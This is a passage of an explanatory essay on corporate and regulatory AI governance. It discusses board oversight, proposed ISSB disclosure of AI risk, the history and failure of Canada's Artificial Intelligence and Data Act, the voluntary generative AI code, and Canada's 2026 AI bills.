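Boards have plenty of room to improve. In a September 2026 survey covered by ITWeb's *AI governance fuels boardroom tension* (2026), 70% of organisations said that automated AI workflows were handling sensitive data without full oversight. The survey covered 1,000 technology, data and security managers at organisations with more than 500 employees in Britain, France, Germany, the Middle East and Africa. The figure probably overstates real neglect, because "full" oversight is a demanding standard and Veeam, which commissioned the survey, sells data-protection software.

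Lawyers at Alston & Bird likewise write in *How Boards Can Shrink The AI Governance Gap* (Law360) that most companies lack both governance structures to match their use of AI and directors who understand it well enough to oversee it. The usual advice is close to Witzel's. In *Boards Must Oversee AI Risk*, the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones recommends putting AI on the agenda of every board meeting and having expertise on the board or available to it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that directors need to understand AI well enough to question assumptions but don't need to become software engineers.

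Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, argues that AI lets directors analyse and question more of what managers tell them, so others may expect more diligence from directors and be less willing to accept ignorance as an excuse. This may take a while, since nearly half of public companies have yet to formally allow AI in board work, according to the same article. Jørgensen founded Competent Boards, whose course introduced Witzel to ESG.

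Witzel and Bhargava expect disclosure to "instill discipline", which is plausible because a company has to calculate a number before publishing it. The parts maker would have discovered its ratio of 0.60 while preparing the report, even if no investor ever read it. However, Witzel and Bhargava offer no evidence that reporting on AI has changed a company's behaviour. They also note that more than 90% of S&P 500 companies already published sustainability reports, which varied widely in transparency and quality.

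Disclosure could even make oversight worse. Egon Zehnder's *Power Steering, Not a Brake* (2026), a summary of a working paper from the executive search firm, warns of "compliance theater". A board that has only completed the formalities feels protected and stops asking whether anything works, so it overlooks a gap it would have known about if it had done nothing.

Lawyers would add to the problem. A rejected applicant's lawyer could make good use of a published ratio of 0.60, so the parts maker's counsel would probably suggest publishing the fairness policy without the figure. This pressure, which the authors barely discuss, means companies will most readily publish policy descriptions, which are the easiest part to fake, and hold back the measurements that would show whether the policy works. A voluntary regime seems particularly exposed, because a company that measures honestly looks worse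 than one that never checked.

### What the ISSB has done since

The ISSB has not adopted the proposal. It issued its general standard, IFRS S1, in June 2023. Witzel and Bhargava's paper appeared two months later but was based on the 2022 draft. IFRS S1 requires a company to disclose sustainability-related risks that could reasonably affect its prospects. This may already cover some AI risks, but the standard has no AI metrics. The IFRS Foundation's (2026) list of the ISSB's work from October 2025 to mid-February 2026 includes climate, nature, the workforce and the SASB standards, but no separate project on AI.

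The revision of the SASB standards is the most likely way for AI disclosure to enter them. The ISSB's *Enhancing the SASB Standards* page describes a July 2025 draft that would overhaul nine standards and make smaller changes to 41 others, and a March 2026 draft covering three more. Much of this first round concerned mining, energy and food. On 22 July 2026, all 12 ISSB members voted to revise the six standards for technology and communications, according to the ISSB's July 2026 update. One of the six covers software and IT services, where Witzel and Bhargava found their gap.

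This is good news for them, though the decision does not mention AI and the board could focus the revision on energy use and data privacy. Any new AI metrics would also be weaker than a full requirement, because companies applying IFRS S1 have to refer to the SASB metrics and consider whether they apply, but can decide that the metrics don't.

In *Research findings on the necessity and feasibility of standard-setting* (2025), ISSB staff reported that investors' interest in AI's implications for workers had "increased significantly" during the ISSB's research project on the workforce. They treated AI as part of workforce transitions, a topic on which they found mixed evidence that investors need better metrics and thought a standard would be hard to write. By 19 November 2026 the ISSB was still discussing terminology, and its *Human Capital* page listed deciding the project's direction as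 the next milestone.

The same staff research hints at which AI disclosures investors would value. Investors wanted better metrics and more about strategy in workforce disclosures. They rarely asked for more about governance, for which the staff thought the general standard was sufficient. If the same holds for AI, the ISSB could skip most of the appendix's questions about committees and concentrate on the measurements for each use.

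Hubert, De Marcellis-Warin and colleagues (2025) have also taken up the case. In *Aligning Sustainability Disclosure Standards with Trustworthy AI Governance*, a report for the Montreal research centre CIRANO, they compared existing ESG indicators with a 2025 pledge on trustworthy AI at work. They found indicators for topics such as training, bias and the protection of personal information, but critical gaps in reporting on the risks and opportunities of AI systems themselves. They recommend sending coordinated feedback to the ISSB on both the SASB revision and the workforce project. Companies can also compare their AI governance with that of their peers through a voluntary scheme that uses UNESCO's standard on AI ethics, as described by Thomson Reuters.

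The ISSB remains an attractive target because of its reach. Forty countries, with 60% of the world's GDP, were moving towards its standards by April 2026, according to the Global Accounting Alliance (2026). But Canada's versions of the standards, finalised in December 2024, are voluntary, and securities regulators there have paused work on a mandatory climate rule, citing competitiveness and developments in the United States, according to CPABC, the British Columbia accountants' body. So even if the ISSB added every AI metric that Witzel and Bhargava want, a Canadian parts maker could choose not to report any of them.

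## What did Witzel say about Canada's AI bill and voluntary code, and what became of them?

The Canadian government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) on 16 June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, a larger bill on privacy and AI. AIDA could have required the parts maker to do much of what investor reporting leaves to its discretion. Witzel expected it to push companies from talking about AI governance to practising it. Parliament never passed AIDA, but the voluntary code that the government introduced as a stopgap has remained in place.

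### How AIDA would have worked

AIDA's duties would have fallen on companies that design, develop, supply or run AI systems. Such a company would have had to:

1. decide whether each system was "high-impact"
2. if it was, identify the risks of harm or biased output and take steps to reduce them
3. monitor whether those steps worked
4. keep records of all this
5. publish a plain-language description of the system and of the steps taken
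6. tell the minister if the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

A further duty concerned anonymized data, as Scassa (2023), in *Regulating AI in Canada*, explains.

In the example of the parts maker, the software passed 20% of male applicants and 12% of female ones. If hiring software counted as high-impact, AIDA would have required the company to look for that gap and reduce it, even though a lawsuit would probably cost less than 1% of its profit. The bill would have covered a harm that the investor's test can miss. But the company would not have had to publish the two percentages. Because the bill did not define "material harm", it was also unclear whether the company would have had to report the 80 women who lost a chance at a job.

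A company that broke these rules could have faced a fine of up to $10 million or 3% of its global revenue. The maximum was $25 million or 5% for the worst offences, such as releasing a system that the company knew was likely to cause serious injury and that did cause it.

The bill left a lot to later regulations, as Gowling WLG's *Generative AI in Canada* points out. The most important gap was the definition of a high-impact system. Most of the duties depended on that definition, so a company reading the bill in 2022 could not tell whether those duties applied to it.

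The minister of innovation, science and industry would have enforced the Act, with powers to demand records, order an audit or make a company stop using a dangerous system. The minister could have appointed an AI and Data Commissioner to help, but the commissioner would have been an official in the minister's department.

### Witzel's forecast

In an opinion piece for CIGI three weeks after the government introduced the bill, Witzel (2022) considered it noteworthy as Canada's first hard law on AI aimed at the private sector. She also wrote that it would take time to learn what companies had to do, how they would prove they had done it, and how the government would enforce the rules.

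Witzel mainly argued that laws of this kind would create a market for AI assurance, services that check whether an AI system is trustworthy. Few companies had a working model of governance, and a legal duty would give the rest "a concrete reason" to build one. She expected the better firms to add AI to their existing risk management. Some would need training, and others an outside auditor. She thought a major market would grow within five years, but she did not predict who would dominate it. Accountants or engineers might learn the extra skills, a new profession might appear, or start-ups might establish themselves first.

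The piece states Witzel's affiliation with NuEnergy.ai, which already sold such services. Her forecast was still reasonable, since financial reporting laws had done much the same for auditors. The forecast has until July 2027 to come true, but AIDA can no longer be the cause in Canada.

She sounded less hopeful a year later. In *AI-Related Risk*, she and Bhargava wrote that regulatory approaches had prompted little practical implementation, which they called a "fundamental weakness." This was a bit harsh on AIDA and the EU's AI Act, because neither was law yet. Few companies will spend money complying with a draft, especially one that does not specify which systems it covers.

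### The critics

Witzel treated the missing details as questions to be settled later, but many critics thought they were the bill's main flaw. Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau, also writing for CIGI, argued that AIDA lacked substance because it relied on undefined terms and left them to be defined later in regulations. They also objected that the minister would write the rules and then act as "judge, jury and executioner" (quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2023). They wanted an independent regulator with its own expert staff.

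Andrew Clement, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, told a parliamentary committee that the industry department's proposed roles involved conflicts of interest, according to the University of Toronto Faculty of Information. The department exists largely to help Canadian industry grow, but under AIDA it might have had to shut down the main product of a company it had funded.

The bill also defined harm as injury, property damage or financial loss suffered by an individual. Suppose an advertising system shows well-paid jobs mostly to people in rich neighbourhoods. Over several years, a poor neighbourhood loses out, but no resident can show that she lost a particular job because of the system. The bill's rule on biased output might not have helped either, because it covered only the grounds in Canadian human rights law, such as race and sex, which do not include living in a poor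 neighbourhood. CIPPIC's *The Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2024), a brief from a technology-law clinic in Ottawa, urged the government to count harms to groups and communities and to extend the Act to federal institutions, including defence and security bodies.

Business critics shared some of these complaints. Michael Fekete, a technology lawyer at Osler, said the government had introduced AIDA without consultations, according to Research Money's *Federal legislation to protect Canadians against AI harms could stifle innovation*. He spoke at a webinar where panellists found the bill ill-defined and too broad. Sookman (2024), in a paper for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, an Ottawa think tank, thought Canada should wait and follow trading partners such as the United States and Britain.

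The two camps agreed that the bill was vague and that the government had consulted too little, but they wanted opposite changes. CIPPIC wanted to widen the Act, while the business side wanted to narrow or delay it. More consultation might have produced clearer definitions, but it could not have satisfied both camps.

In her 2024 interview with Voices of Leadership, Witzel said there was "quite a hue and cry" over whether the public had been consulted enough, but did not say whether she agreed. She seems to have sympathized partly with the legislators, who had to explain the technology to people while asking their opinion of it. She did not raise the same concern about the EU, whose proposal followed what she described as three years of extensive global consultation.

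### The government's case and its amendments

The government argued that a framework with few details could keep up with the technology, because ministers can change regulations much faster than Parliament can change an Act. It promised to consult on the regulations and to wait about two years after the bill passed before applying the duties.

ChatGPT's release five months after the bill somewhat strengthened this argument, because a detailed list of risky systems written in June 2022 would probably have left out general-purpose chatbots. Witzel and Bhargava made the related point in 2023 that generative AI had shown why AI laws would have to evolve, including their definitions and how they divide responsibility between companies.

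But a law can list high-risk uses and still be flexible. The EU put its list in an annex that companies can read and the European Commission can update.

The Canadian government moved in this direction in late 2023, when it sent the committee studying the bill a set of amendments. These named seven classes of high-impact system:

- employment decisions, such as hiring and promotion
- decisions about whether to provide someone with a service, and at what price
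- biometric identification and analysis
- moderating and ranking content on online platforms
- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and tribunals
- law enforcement

The list would clearly have included the parts maker's applicant ranking but not its welding robots. It mostly matches Witzel's idea of high-stakes AI, except that it includes the ranking of online content. Each recommendation in a social media feed is as trivial as one from Netflix, but the concern is the combined effect of millions of them.

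The amendments also added duties for general-purpose AI, separated the responsibilities of developers from those of the companies that run a system, and set out the commissioner's role more clearly. They answered much of the complaint about vagueness but did not settle the one about independence, which CIPPIC raised again in January 2024. The committee had not adopted the amendments when the bill died.

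### Witzel on the EU and the pace of regulation

Witzel describes the EU as the most progressive regulator of AI but declines to say whether its law is good or bad. Her reason is that other jurisdictions consider it too prescriptive and think it will dampen innovation. She is not quite neutral, though, since in the same interview she said it was reassuring that regulators were working out how to put principles into practice, and cited the EU's requirements for risk management and management systems as an example.

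She was also fairly optimistic about how quickly governments were regulating AI. In her 2021 talks on AI governance, she would say there was almost no regulation. By 2024 the EU had passed its AI Act and many American states had laws on particular uses of AI. She accepted that regulation would still trail the technology, but thought governments were starting much earlier than they had with computers and data.

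Witzel was right that Canada started early. It introduced AIDA before most people had heard of generative AI, but still ended up with no law. Rushing may have slowed the bill, because the government skipped consultation at the beginning and then spent much of the next two years answering people who had wanted it.

### The voluntary code

François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, launched the voluntary code for advanced generative AI in Montreal on 27 September 2023, 13 days after a short consultation ended. Baldridge and Sandhu write in *Uncovering gaps in Canada’s Voluntary Code of Conduct for generative AI* that the launch coincided with the start of the committee's review of Bill C-27.

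Canada's industry department, ISED (2023), published the voluntary code, which has 18 measures under six headings: accountability, safety, fairness and equity, transparency, human oversight and monitoring, and validity and robustness. How many apply to a company depends on whether it develops a system or manages its operation, and on whether the public can use the system.

| Measures that apply | Developer | Manager |
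|---|---|---|
| System not open to the public | 12 | 5 |
| System open to the public | 16 | 6 |

All developers promise to check their training data for bias, have people attack the system to find weaknesses, and keep a database of reported incidents. If the public can use the system, they also promise outside audits before release, a description of the training data and a free way to detect what the system has generated. Managers make fewer promises, which include assessing foreseeable harms, watching for them after launch and making sure nobody mistakes the system for a human.

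Few of these are guardrails in Witzel's sense. For instance, a developer has to test for biased output, but the code doesn't say how much bias is too much. A signatory could comply by setting a limit and naming someone to enforce it, or by running a few tests and filing the results.

About a dozen organisations signed at the launch, including BlackBerry, Cohere and Telus, according to iNFOnews' *Ottawa rolls out voluntary code of conduct for AI*. ISED now lists 46. The code's introduction gives ChatGPT, DALL·E 2 and Midjourney as examples of the systems it covers, but OpenAI and Midjourney are not on the list, and neither are Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. OpenAI and those last four had made broadly similar promises to the White House in July 2023. Some signatories are unlikely to build such systems, including a charity for blind people and Québec's regulator of real estate brokers.

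The case for the code was that companies could start following it at once. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a government official told MPs that it was "a bridge" to regulation. The code used the same general headings as the government's plans for AIDA, so companies that signed early would be better prepared for the law. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce's *Submission to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada* supported a code as long as it was non-binding and lasted only until AIDA passed.

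Christelle Tessono, a technology policy researcher, said in February 2024 that the code's main flaw was that companies don't have to sign it and face no penalty under the code for breaking their commitments. She told MPs that protecting Canadians from generative AI requires enforceable rules, according to openparliament.ca (2024). A company that advertised its compliance while ignoring the code might break the law against misleading claims, but one that signed and ignored the code without advertising compliance would risk very little.

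The code was defensible as a stopgap, because it took only weeks to produce and it is hard to see how it made anyone less safe. The argument for it was much weaker once no law was coming to replace it. In her 2024 interview, Witzel mentioned voluntary codes only in passing, as one of several approaches countries were taking, and did not discuss Canada's.

### What happened after AIDA

Bill C-27 passed second reading in April 2023 and was still in committee when the government prorogued Parliament in January 2025, which ended every unfinished government bill. A new government would have to start again, according to MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada*. Brandusescu and Sieber (2025), in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, blame a series of missed opportunities that delayed the Act until it lapsed. They are probably right, though sharing a bill with a contested privacy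 law, which the same committee had to get through, also hurt AIDA.

The next government chose not to revive it. Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a national strategy called "AI for All" on 4 June 2026, and ministers introduced two relevant bills within two weeks.

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would ban children under 16 from social media and give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly. The companies would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and have a plan for users who talk about suicide or violence, but there would be no minimum age for chatbots, according to the Saskatchewan radio station CKOM. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill a good first step whose effect would depend on how the government works out the details (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*), which is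 much the same as what people had said about AIDA.

Bill C-36, a new privacy law for the private sector, would require companies to be open about their use of AI, The Logic (2026) reported. It also has rules for automated decisions. A new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission could issue binding orders and fine companies up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue, according to CFJC Today. That is as high as AIDA's top fine. But C-36 does not bring back AIDA's general duties to assess and reduce the risks of high-impact systems, the AI Governance Tracker notes.

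Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said in June that the bills before Parliament gave the government the tools it needed to deal with public distrust of AI, according to The Logic. Maroussia Lévesque, one of AIDA's early critics, disagreed. In Unpublished's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It*, she said the national AI strategy left people affected by AI systems unprotected. Another expert quoted there wanted town halls and a white paper before any new AI law.

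Coutinho and Potts (2026) write in *Building Trust through Governance* that the government attributes low trust in AI partly to low AI literacy. But education will do little to raise trust among people who understand the technology well enough and still doubt that anyone will stop a company from misusing it.

Parliament remains interested in AI. On 1 December 2026, Legree (2026) reported in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda* that a permanent committee on AI had support from several parties.

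### What binds a Canadian company now

Canada has no comprehensive AI law and relies on general laws and rules for particular sectors, as Osler's *Finding the balance* (2026) explains. A company that uses AI therefore has to work out which of its ordinary legal duties apply:

- Human rights law forbids discrimination in areas such as hiring and lending, whether a person or a model makes the decision.
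- The federal privacy law, PIPEDA, limits how companies collect and use personal information. Some provinces have their own versions, and in Québec a company must tell people when it makes a decision about them entirely by machine.
- Securities law covers what listed companies tell investors about AI. Regulators explained how in a December 2024 notice, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2025* (2025).
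- Banks and insurers also answer to a federal regulator, whose guideline on the risks of models, including AI, is due to take effect in May 2027.
- In Ontario, since January 2026, employers with at least 25 staff must say in public job advertisements if they use AI to screen applicants.

The Algorithmic Impact Assessment binds federal departments, not companies.

Stevenson and da Mota think Canada should now focus on coordinating its existing rules. This would help a bank that answers to several regulators, and it is much easier than passing another AIDA. It would help less where the existing rules depend on someone complaining.

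If the parts maker is in Ontario, for example, its job advertisements have to mention the ranking software, and a woman whom the software rejects because of her sex can bring a human rights claim. To have much of a case, she would need to know how the software's pass rates for men and women compared. AIDA would probably have made the company check for a gap between those rates, but the current rules don't require the company to calculate them.
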